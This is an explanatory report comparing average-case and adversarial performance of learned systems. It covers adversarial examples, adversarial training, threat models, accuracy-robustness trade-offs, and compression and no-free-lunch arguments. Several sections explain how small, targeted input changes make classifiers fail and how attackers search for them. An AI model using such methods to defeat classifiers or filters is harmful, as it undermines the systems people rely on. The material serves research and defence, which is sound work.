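# Typical-case and adversarial-case performance of learned reasoning systems

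## What typical, worst-case and adversarial performance mean

A learned reasoning system is a computer program that gets from a question to an answer in a way it learned through training, rather than by following rules a programmer wrote by hand. The simplest kind is a classifier, which takes an input such as a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Language models that work through a problem step by step are more elaborate. Many of these systems do very well on the inputs they ordinarily meet and badly on inputs that someone has chosen to make them fail. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that even where a system beats people on ordinary inputs, an opponent can often reduce its accuracy to the level of random guessing. Whether a system that performs well on ordinary inputs must be weak against opponents is disputed, and the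 answer depends a good deal on what "performance" and "must" mean.

### Three kinds of risk

Researchers grade a system with a loss function, which is large when the answer is bad and small when it is good. For a classifier, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. L(θ, x, y) is the loss of a model with parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, on input x when the correct answer is y. D is the distribution of inputs and correct answers in the system's normal use.

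Average risk is the expected loss over that distribution:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Typical-case performance is the mean loss over many questions drawn as they usually arise in the world. With the 0-or-1 loss, this mean is the error rate, and one minus the error rate is standard accuracy, also called clean accuracy.

Worst-case risk drops the probabilities. Fix a set A of inputs with their correct answers, and take the largest loss anywhere in it:

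$$R_{\text{worst}}(\theta)=\max_{(x,y)\in A}L(\theta,x,y)$$

By this standard, a classifier that makes even one mistake anywhere in A has a risk of 1, the same as a classifier that is always wrong.

Adversarial risk mixes the two. Let S be the set of changes that an opponent may make to an input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define the risk as

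$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Adversarial risk is the average loss over randomly drawn ordinary inputs when an opponent applies to each one the change δ, from the allowed set S, that causes the greatest loss. The definition keeps the correct answer y fixed, so it only makes sense if S is small enough that no allowed change alters the true answer, for example by turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. With the 0-or-1 loss, one minus the adversarial risk is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the system gets right under every allowed change.

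Suppose a classifier labels 95 out of 100 photographs correctly, and an opponent can alter 55 of those 95 so that the classifier mislabels them. Standard accuracy is 95%, robust accuracy is 40%, and the worst case over the whole set is failure because the classifier mislabels at least one photograph.

If the adversary may leave the input unchanged, the largest loss over the allowed changes is at least as high as the loss on the original input. Every model's adversarial risk is therefore at least as high as its average risk. For the same reason, robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, so a gap between them is not evidence of a trade-off. A trade-off exists if the model with the lowest average risk has a higher adversarial risk than some other model.

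*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard between the average and the worst case, in which a model must withstand most of the allowed changes. It argues that requiring a model to withstand all of them is overly conservative and reduces ordinary performance too much. The standard is reasonable when the changes occur naturally, but less reassuring when someone is searching for the changes that make the model fail.

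### Rare inputs, shifted distributions and opponents

One reason a good test score can mislead is that failures may be rare. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, so testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. A few thousand samples are enough to estimate an average but nearly useless for finding a maximum. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out that a learned classifier can have good ordinary accuracy and still fail on some inputs, provided those inputs together have very little probability.

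Distribution shift can occur without an adversary, when a system receives inputs from a source unlike the one it trained on. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) traces many failures under distribution shift to shortcut correlations, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training environment but not elsewhere. For example, a classifier that recognises cows largely by the grass under them might fail on a cow on a beach. Performance after a shift is still an average, but over a new distribution, so anyone with a sample from that distribution can measure the drop in performance and retrain.

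Collecting samples and retraining can fail against an opponent who knows the system. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains this in terms of who moves first. If the attacker has to settle on a procedure before seeing the defender's model, the procedure amounts to a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. If the attacker moves second and builds each input from the finished model's parameters, there is no fixed distribution to train on. When the defender retrains, the attacker builds new inputs from the new model.

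### Threat models

Adversarial performance is meaningful only if the attacker is limited in some way, since an attacker who can replace the entire input can remove the question. A threat model specifies those limits. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any error or one particular error. For example, a malware author only wants a virus scanner to mistake malware for harmless software. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows the model and all its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. The usual advice is to assume that the attacker knows the design. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it is public except a small, replaceable key. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs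 Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also counts the computational effort that an attack needs.

For images, the most common limit on an attacker's capability is a cap ε on how much any pixel value may change, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the change to the image. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual cap is 8/255 of the full brightness range.

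Gilmer and colleagues think this cap applies to few real attackers. Their example is a pirate who restreams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can make visible changes, such as cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because viewers will accept anything that leaves the fight watchable. Gilmer and colleagues therefore use "adversarial example" for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Most of the literature, like this report, reserves the term for an altered input whose correct answer has not changed. Carlini and colleagues concede that the pixel cap matches real threats poorly, but they defend it as a necessary test, because a system that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones. Passing the test does not guarantee that a system will withstand those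 less restricted changes.

A robustness figure is specific to the threat model used to measure it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing attack success rates across different threat models or attacker goals, because the rates measure different risks.

### How researchers found adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They tested an assumption that most people in computer vision held without much thought, that a network that classifies an image correctly will also correctly classify every image that looks the same to a person. They took an image x and a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that made the network output l while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a standard numerical optimiser to approximate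 the solution.

The search succeeded for every network and sample tested. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a row of assorted photographs "ostrich" after changes that a viewer could hardly see. The direction of a change mattered much more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, an average distortion of about 0.06 caused 100% error in a small two-layer network, while random noise of size 0.3, roughly five times larger, caused only 5%.

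The altered digits also caused errors in networks they were not made for. Those made for a somewhat larger two-layer network caused 20.3% error in the smaller one, and a good share also caused errors in networks the team had trained on entirely separate data. The errors therefore were not an accident of one training run.

Szegedy and colleagues described the failures as improbable "pockets" around ordinary images, which random sampling would seldom hit. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation that does not require such pockets. Many tiny changes to an image add up when they all push the model's output in the same direction.

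### The linear case, worked through

Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and answers "yes" if s is positive and "no" if it is negative. It has 10,000 inputs, as in a 100-by-100-pixel grey image, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An opponent may change each input by 0.03.

To raise the score, the opponent moves each input in the direction of its own weight's sign. Every input then contributes 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, always upward, and the total is

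$$10{,}000\times 0.0003 = 3.$$

To lower the score by 3, the opponent flips all the signs.

Now choose the signs by tossing a coin for each input. The individual contributions are the same size, but about half of them point up and half down, and they mostly cancel. The expected shift is zero. The typical size of the shift, its standard deviation, grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

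$$\sqrt{10{,}000}\times 0.0003 = 0.03.$$

Chosen signs therefore move the score a hundred times as far as random signs, even though no input changes by more than before. If ordinary images have scores about 1 or 2 away from zero, the opponent can flip nearly every answer. Random noise would need a fluctuation of more than thirty standard deviations to flip one.

If a linear model has n inputs with an average weight size of m, and each input can change by at most ε, an adversarial change can shift the output by εmn, while a random change typically shifts it by about εm√n. The ratio between the two is about √n, so it grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the effect on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% when each pixel was changed by 0.25 in an adversarially chosen direction.

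Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. As evidence, they made a linear approximation of a deep network around each image, computed the best signed change for that approximation, and found that the network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting digits. This shows that the approximation is good enough to guide an attacker, but not that linearity is the whole cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) reports no consensus on the mechanism and proposes another candidate, superposition, in which a network packs more features into its internal signals than those signals have dimensions.

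Recent measurements are evidence against the view that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around 100 CIFAR-10 images for the nearest points where a classifier's answer switches. They found up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which that boundary was close. When they sampled the space between those directions, the distance to the boundary mostly grew slowly and smoothly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated that the region an ordinary network confidently assigns to a single class, such as "cat", extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of the image space, compared with roughly 20 for natural pictures of one class. If that estimate is right, almost any image is close to one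 that the network confidently mislabels.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

If random noise rarely finds the damaging direction, training on noisy inputs should do little good. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this. Networks that trained with random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel still misclassified between 86% and 90% of the adversarial digits. A network that trained on adversarial digits, which the experimenters rebuilt continually to suit its current state, misclassified 17.9%. This is adversarial training, and Mądry and colleagues gave it the form that most later work uses:

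$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change with the highest loss for a given model and input. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding parameters that make even that highest loss low on average. In practice, the trainer alternates between the two for each batch of examples, first running a search that increases the loss in small steps within the allowed set, then adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered examples. Each round of training takes more computation than usual because the search has to run again whenever the parameters change.

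If the formula's inner maximum is small for an input, no allowed change to that input can do much harm, whatever method an attacker uses. But a step-by-step search for that maximum may stop at a local peak and miss a higher one. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found peaks of very similar height, with no outliers. They took this as good evidence that the search comes close to the true maximum, at least among attacks that follow the slope of the loss, though they noted that isolated higher peaks could still exist. Their best networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, accuracy measured against attacks is always an upper estimate of true robust accuracy, because a better attack may yet appear.

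### Four meanings of "must sacrifice"

The claim that a system must give up adversarial performance to gain typical-case performance can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The strictest type is logical necessity, meaning that the loss follows from the definitions and no discovery could remove it. For example, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any learner's advantage on some problems is exactly offset by its disadvantage on others when performance is averaged uniformly over every possible target function.

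A statistical conflict between accuracy and robustness is narrower because it depends on the data distribution, but where it exists, more data will not remove it. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task with one robust feature that agrees with the correct answer 95% of the time and many weak features that are each only slightly predictive. Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy, but an opponent can reverse them all with a small change to each, and these changes add up as they do in the linear case. The paper proves that any classifier with error rate δ on ordinary inputs has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), where p is how often the robust feature agrees with the correct answer. With p = 0.95, a classifier that reaches 99% on ordinary inputs cannot exceed 19% against the opponent, while one that uses only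 the robust feature gets 95% in both cases. The trade-off is unavoidable in this task, but whether photographs or sentences resemble the task is an empirical question.

Robustness sometimes requires more training data but no loss of accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues studied two overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions, one for each class. In their setting, a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 1% ordinary error. To reach the same error when an adversary can change each coordinate by up to a fixed amount, any learning algorithm needs about √d times as many examples, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. When d is 10,000, √d is 100. With enough examples, the same simple classifier is both accurate and robust.

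The weakest claim is that the systems built so far show a gap. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared published robust classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, with the pixel cap at 8/255, the robust models' standard accuracy was on average 12.01 percentage points below that of the best ordinary model, but only 7.59 points below that of ordinary models with matching architectures. The ten most robust models averaged 5.85 points below the best ordinary model, and one of them combined 93.6% standard accuracy with 75.28% robust accuracy. Their average shortfall was therefore smaller than that of the robust models overall, whereas it would be expected to be larger if standard accuracy fell by a fixed amount for each point of robust accuracy gained.

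## The argument from compression and no-free-lunch theorems

Better methods might shrink the accuracy shortfall that *VanillaBench* measured on CIFAR-10, but they would not shrink a loss that follows from arithmetic. Data compression involves such a loss, because any program that makes some files shorter must make others longer. If learning is a kind of compression, a system that does unusually well on ordinary inputs ought to do badly on some others, and an adversary could search for those.

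This form of the argument is a reconstruction. It combines theorems that different people proved for different purposes, and the inferences connecting them are weaker than the theorems themselves.

### Why no compressor shortens everything

A lossless compressor turns each file into a code from which a decompressor can recover the file exactly, so two different files need two different codes. There are 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones. The number of shorter strings, counting the empty one, is

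$$1+2+4+\dots+2^{n-1}=2^n-1,$$

which is one too few. For n = 3 there are eight strings and only seven shorter ones. Whatever the compressor's design, at least one string of each length does not get shorter.

The shortage is much worse for larger savings. Saving at least 10 bits requires a code of at most n − 10 bits, and only 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1 such codes exist, so fewer than 1 in 512 strings of length n can be compressed that much. For a saving of at least 20 bits, the fraction is less than 1 in 500,000.

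A similar count shows that a compressor that shortens one string must lengthen another. Suppose a compressor shortens some string x to m bits and never lengthens any string. There are 2ᵐ⁺¹ − 1 strings of at most m bits, and since none of them grows, their codes also have at most m bits. Including x, which is longer than m bits, 2ᵐ⁺¹ strings must share 2ᵐ⁺¹ − 1 possible codes, so at least two strings have the same code and the decompressor cannot tell them apart.

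How large the cost has to be is a matter of budgeting. When a sender transmits codes one after another, the receiver needs to know where each one ends. A prefix code solves this by never using one codeword as the beginning of another. In an example from Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, the codewords for messages 1 to 4 are 0, 10, 110 and 111, and the stream 0111100 can only mean 1, 4, 2, 1. The Kraft inequality states that a prefix code with codeword lengths l₁, l₂, … exists exactly when

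$$\sum_i 2^{-l_i}\le 1.$$

A codeword of length l takes up 2⁻ˡ of the budget because that fraction of all long bit sequences begins with it, and no other codeword may begin any of those sequences. A one-bit codeword therefore takes up half the budget, and a ten-bit codeword about a thousandth. The inequality also holds for every other code that a receiver can decode without ambiguity.

The four-message code uses the whole budget, ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1, as does a plain code that gives every message two bits. If the four messages occur with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, the first code averages 1.75 bits, fewer than the plain code's two. If all four are equally common, it averages 2.25 bits. An adversary trying to waste the sender's bandwidth would request only messages 3 and 4, which take three bits each. With four messages, any code that gives one of them fewer than two bits must give another more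 than two, so improving the typical case here does make the worst case worse.

### Prediction as compression

A codeword of length l uses 2⁻ˡ of a total of 1, and probabilities also sum to 1, so the codeword's length can be treated as a probability of 2⁻ˡ. Conversely, if a predictor gives probability p to the event that actually comes next, a code can record that event in about log₂(1/p) bits. Researchers call log₂(1/p) the log loss.

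*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains arithmetic coding, the standard way to build such a code. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to the model's probabilities. If the model gives the letter A a probability of 0.45, A gets the interval from 0 to 0.45. If the model then gives I a probability of 0.6, the text "AI" gets an interval of width 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 inside A's interval. After the last letter, the width of the interval equals the probability the model gave the whole text. The encoder sends a binary fraction that identifies this interval, and a decoder with the same model retraces the steps to recover the text. A likely text has a wide interval, which takes few binary digits to identify.

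Language models learn to predict the next fragment of text, and their training minimises this same log loss. They are therefore trained with a maximum-compression objective, as Delétang and colleagues put it. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) draws the same equivalence. Compression was linked to intelligence before these models existed. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the link from Claude Shannon's 1948 work to Matthew Mahoney's 1999 proposal of text compression as an intelligence test, and to the Hutter Prize, a contest in compressing Wikipedia.

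The probabilities a predictor assigns to possible next words must sum to 1. Suppose it gives 99% to one word and divides the remaining 1% equally among 10,000 others. The expected word then takes about 0.015 bits to encode, and each of the others takes about 20. An opponent who writes the text can choose one of the unlikely words every time.

Delétang and colleagues measured how well a model compresses data that it does not fit. They trained three small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on 100 million bytes of Wikipedia. They then used these networks, two families of large pretrained models and ordinary software such as gzip to compress a gigabyte each of several kinds of data, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

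| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Random data |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 48.1% | 100.1% |
| Transformer, 200,000 parameters | 30.9% | 195.5% |
| Transformer, 800,000 parameters | 21.7% | 200.1% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 224.0% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 103.2% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 100.8% |

The results for the three small Transformers fit the argument. The better one of them compresses text, the more it lengthens random data, and the largest also more than doubles the size of images and speech. The large pretrained models do not show this tradeoff. They compress text far better than the small ones, yet Chinchilla lengthens random data by less than 1%. A compressor that shortens some strings must lengthen others, but there are so many random strings that it can lengthen each one very slightly.

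These percentages don't count the model's parameters, which the decompressor also needs. With them included, Chinchilla's compressed version of the gigabyte of text is about 140 times as large as the original.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A similar balance holds for learners. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learners over all possible target functions (the true rules that give each input its correct answer), counting only errors on inputs absent from the training data. Loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, each makes fewer errors than the other on equally many targets. Averaged uniformly over all targets, every learner has the same error rate, which is one half when there are two possible answers.

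Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible bowls. A target function labels each bowl tasty (T) or not tasty (N), so there are 2⁸ = 256 targets. Suppose the learner has tried six of the bowls and none was tasty. Four targets still fit what it has seen, one for each way of labelling the other two bowls. The table gives the error rates on those two bowls for three possible learners.

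| True labels of the two unseen bowls | Learner predicts N, N | Learner predicts T, T | Learner predicts N, T |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, N | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| N, T | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| T, N | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| T, T | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The first learner follows the obvious pattern and the second predicts the opposite, but their average errors are the same. This would be true even if the first six bowls had not all been bad. The 256 targets fall into 64 groups of four, one for each possible set of labels on those six bowls, and any learner's errors average ½ in every group.

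Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes the balance as an equation for a sister theorem about search algorithms, which look for the input with the best score. For any set B of problems,

$$\sum_{f\in B}\mathbb{E}[\Phi\mid f,\mathcal{A}]=\text{constant}-\sum_{f\notin B}\mathbb{E}[\Phi\mid f,\mathcal{A}],$$

where Φ is the measure of performance and the constant is the same for every algorithm 𝒜. Whatever an algorithm adds to its total on B, it takes off its total on all other problems. Cullen Schaffer, who published a version of the learning theorem in 1994, called it a conservation law.

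Cross-validation tests several learners on held-out data and keeps the best. Wolpert's "anti-cross-validation" keeps the worst, and the theorem implies that it does just as well under the uniform average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace this to the average itself. If every labelling of the unseen inputs is equally likely, past answers carry no information about new ones, so adopting that average means assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert uses the uniform average to show that any preference for one learner over another rests on an assumption about which problems will come up. He does not claim that the average describes the real world.

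Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept a weaker result that does not rely on an average. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. Specialisation is unavoidable in that sense, but the result does not show how much it reduces performance.

### Uses of the theorem in arguments about intelligence

The best-known use of the theorem against general intelligence is in AI researcher François Chollet's essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet denies that "general" intelligence exists, arguing that "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems" (reprinted in Mind Matters, 2018). He infers that intelligence only makes sense relative to particular problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI risk, replied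 within weeks in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The introductory site AISafety.info has also published a response to arguments of this kind.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel came closer to claiming a trade-off. *Intelligence is not Artificial* quotes his 2017 line, "Superintelligence is a free lunch, and there are no free lunches". Hoel draws an analogy to evolution, in which a mutation that fits an organism to one environment makes it less fit for others. The theorem does not establish that analogy.

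A paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and several co-authors argues that definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem if they claim true generality, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had earlier accused LeCun of confusing general with universal intelligence. But Hassabis also accepted that the theorem constrains any practical, finite system, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports.

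The forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* describes the existing theorems as uninteresting because nobody needs a system that does well in all environments, and doing well in most would be enough. It raises the possibility that a stronger theorem might rule out even doing well in most environments, but does not claim that such a theorem exists.

### From a loss somewhere to an opponent

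These writers all discuss how general a system can be, and applying their argument to opponents takes some further reasoning. Training fits a system to problems that commonly occur, so the system performs better on those and, by the no-free-lunch theorem, worse on others. Training also determines which inputs the system gets wrong, and if the finished model gives one answer to each input, that set is fixed. Random tests may miss these inputs, but an opponent with a copy of the model can search for them, as Szegedy and colleagues did.

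The argument also has to assume that some of the theorem's losses fall on inputs that can occur in the actual world and that an opponent can reach, an assumption that critics dispute. Those losses arise under other target functions, for which the correct answers are different, whereas an adversarial example changes only the input. In the oatmeal case, a hostile cook can choose which bowl to serve but not which bowls are tasty. If the two unseen bowls really are bad, the learner that predicts N for both is correct whichever of them the cook serves.

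Methods with equal average performance can still differ in their worst cases. In an earlier working paper, Wolpert (1995) noted that cross-validation and its opposite have the same average performance, but that cross-validation may have better minimax properties, meaning that it may do less badly on its least favourable target.

### Li and Vitányi's theorem

A result about running time gives some reason to think that an algorithm's worst inputs have shorter descriptions than random strings do. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string x. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list of results. The universal distribution m gives each string x the weight 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾, so a string whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million,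 and most long strings have almost none.

Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, proved that if inputs follow the universal distribution, which gives more weight to inputs that are easier to describe, any algorithm that always finishes has an average running time of the same order as its worst. Their example is Quicksort, a common sorting algorithm. Its average time on randomly shuffled lists of n items grows as n log n, while its worst time grows as n², typically on lists that are already sorted or nearly so. Such lists are so rare that they hardly affect an average in which every list counts equally. But a sorted list is easy to describe, so the universal distribution gives it enough weight to raise the average to order n².

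The proof turns this into a general construction. Let T(n) be the algorithm's longest running time on any input of length n, and let wₙ be the first input, in dictionary order, that takes that long. A short program can find wₙ by running the algorithm on every input of length n and keeping the first of the slowest. Now define a second distribution P that moves all the weight m gives to inputs of length n onto wₙ alone. A program can approximate P from below, and the universal distribution has the property that, for every such P, there is a constant c with

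$$c\,m(x)\ge P(x)\quad\text{for all }x.$$

So wₙ has at least a fraction 1/c of the weight that m gives to inputs of its length. The average time for that length is then between T(n)/c and T(n), so it stays within a factor of c of T(n) however large n becomes.

The practical value of the guarantee depends on c, which is exponential in the length of the shortest program for P. If that program is 1,000 bits long, about the size of a short text message, c is around 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the theorem guarantees only that the average is at least the worst case divided by a number with some 300 digits. A program that has to include the parameters of a neural network would be millions or billions of bits long. The guarantee is useful only when the worst inputs have a simple pattern, as sorted lists do. Li and Vitanyi also say that the average gets closer to the worst case as the worst inputs get easier to describe.

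They still think the result matters for real programs. Sorted and nearly sorted lists are common in practice, and inputs from a simple process tend to be simple themselves. If so, the usual textbook average, which weights all inputs equally, can be misleadingly favourable.

Bogdanov and Trevisan's *Average-Case Complexity* gives a version of the theorem for wrong answers rather than slow ones. Suppose a fast algorithm tries to solve a yes-or-no problem whose right answers some program, perhaps a very slow one, can compute. Suppose also that, under the universal distribution, the algorithm errs on inputs of length n with probability at most 1/n³. Any input it gets wrong must then have a small weight, and therefore a complexity of at least roughly 2 log₂ n bits. But the phrase "the first input of length n that the algorithm gets wrong" describes such an input in little more than the roughly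 log₂ n bits needed to state n. For large n these two facts contradict each other, so the algorithm makes no mistakes beyond some length.

Under the universal distribution, an algorithm that does well enough on average has almost no bad cases left for an opponent to find. This differs from the no-free-lunch result, in which gains on some problems are offset by losses on others. If a system has a high average but many failures, either its average was measured on another distribution that gives its simplest failures too little weight, or its error rate is above the theorem's threshold. Ordinary test sets certainly follow other distributions. Bogdanov and Trevisan add that there may be no efficient way to sample from the universal distribution.

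An opponent can make little practical use of the proof. Its procedure for finding a mistake is short to write down, but it checks every input of a given length in turn, and even at 32 by 32 pixels there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible black-and-white images.

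## Where the compression analogy fails for reasoning

A lossless compressor that shortens some files must lengthen others, but the counting proof doesn't require it to lengthen them by much. A small addition to any compressor ensures that it never lengthens a file by more than one bit.

### A one-bit limit on the loss

The compressor can add a one-bit flag to the front of each compressed file. A 0 means the rest is the compressor's usual output, and a 1 means the rest is the original file, unchanged. The program compresses each file and keeps whichever version is shorter. No file can then grow by more than one bit, and files that used to shrink lose only one bit of their saving.

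The largest of Delétang and colleagues' small Transformers compressed data in pieces of 2,048 bytes (16,384 bits) and more than doubled the size of random data. If a one-bit flag marked each piece as either compressed or stored unchanged, Wikipedia text would still take 17.0% of its original size, and the random data would take about 100.006%.

The Kraft budget has room for this. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and storing each one raw behind a flag takes n + 1 bits, so together the raw strings use

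$$2^n\times 2^{-(n+1)}=\tfrac12.$$

The other half is available for short codewords. For files of 1,000 bits, it can hold 2⁹⁹ codewords of 100 bits each, because 2⁹⁹ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is also one half. About 6 × 10²⁹ files can therefore shrink to a tenth of their size while no file grows by more than a thousandth. Those files are still a tiny fraction of all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ files, as the counting proof requires. The loss per file is small because it is spread over nearly all the files.

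Prediction has an equivalent of the flag. Let p(x) be the probability a predictor gives to a whole text x, and let u(x) be the same for every text of that length. The mixture

$$q(x)=\tfrac12p(x)+\tfrac12u(x)$$

is never less than half of either, so its log loss is at most one bit above the lower of the two. Take the earlier predictor that gives one word 99% and 10,000 others the remaining 1%. If an opponent writes 1,000 words and chooses an unlikely one every time, the predictor needs about 19,930 bits. Guessing evenly among all the words needs about 13,290, and the mixture needs at most one more than that. On 1,000 expected words, the mixture needs about 15.5 bits and the original predictor about 14.5.

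The flag keeps the compressor from doing worse than storing the file unchanged, but it does not make the opponent's file any shorter. It also relies on an easy test, because the program can compare the two lengths before choosing. A classifier usually has no way to check whether its answer is wrong, and it has no equivalent of storing the file unchanged, though some systems with proven guarantees do keep a slower, safer algorithm as a fallback.

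### Correct answers do not use up a budget

Answering one question correctly does not limit how well a system can answer another, whereas a short codeword for one file uses part of a fixed budget and leaves less for the other files.

Addition is a simple example. The method taught in school goes column by column from the right. In each column it adds the two digits and any carry, writes down the last digit of the total, and carries 1 if the total is 10 or more. No column can total more than 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is never more than 1. If the digits so far and the carry are right, the next digit and carry are right too, so by induction the whole sum is right, however long the numbers are. The method is therefore right on all 10⁴⁰ ordered pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits, and its average and worst-case errors are both zero.

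For a method that adds two numbers correctly, the losses in the no-free-lunch theorem come from targets other than the sum. If the target were "the sum, plus one if both numbers are odd", for example, the method would be wrong a quarter of the time. An opponent who chooses only the two numbers cannot cause those losses, because that choice doesn't change the target.

A predictor that gives one answer more probability must give less to other answers to the same question, but this does not limit the probabilities it gives to answers to other questions. If it gives 99% to the answer 7 for 3 + 4, it has only 1% left for all other answers, which does no harm because they are all wrong. The limit matters when the opponent decides the answer as well as the question, for example by writing the text that a language model has to predict.

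Answers to different questions can still compete for a system's finite parameters, training data and running time. An arbitrary yes-or-no function on 20-bit inputs has 2²⁰ independent answers, which take about a million bits to record. A model with 100,000 parameters of 8 bits each holds at most 800,000 bits, so it cannot represent most of these functions exactly, and correcting one answer may make another wrong. Addition needs very little storage because a short program generates every answer. How much answers compete therefore depends on how complex the target function is relative to the model's capacity, and a larger model can reduce the competition.

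### Replies to the no-free-lunch theorem

The most common reply to the no-free-lunch theorem is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible functions, as the theorem's average assumes. In *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the theorem applies to functions made by rolling a die for each input, and that planning or inventing technology is very different from guessing die rolls. The theorem does not rule out an AI that could do the work of the world's entire research community with everyone thinking a thousand times faster.

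Byrnes refers readers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who makes a similar argument in Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*. Yudkowsky accepts that no strategy gains in every possible universe, but says that the real universe is far more ordered than a random one. He also objects that a theorem that ruled out machine intelligence would rule out human brains as well. He accepts that some theorems of this general kind do impose real limits, as the second law of thermodynamics does in ruling out perpetual motion.

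These replies reject the uniform average but don't replace it. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) propose replacing it with Solomonoff's prior, which is closely related to the universal distribution and favours functions that short programs can compute. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method based on this prior, uses every program that fits the data so far and gives shorter ones more weight.

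They proved that, with this weighting, some learner does better than chance. Suppose each n-bit string is labeled 0 or 1, and the learner sees all but a fixed number k of the labels. For large enough n, its expected error on the remaining labels is below one half. The proof relies on the function that labels every string 1. This function is so simple that its weight stays above some fixed value as n grows, while the other functions that agree with it on all the visible labels have less and less weight. A learner that sees only 1s can therefore do better than chance by guessing 1 again.

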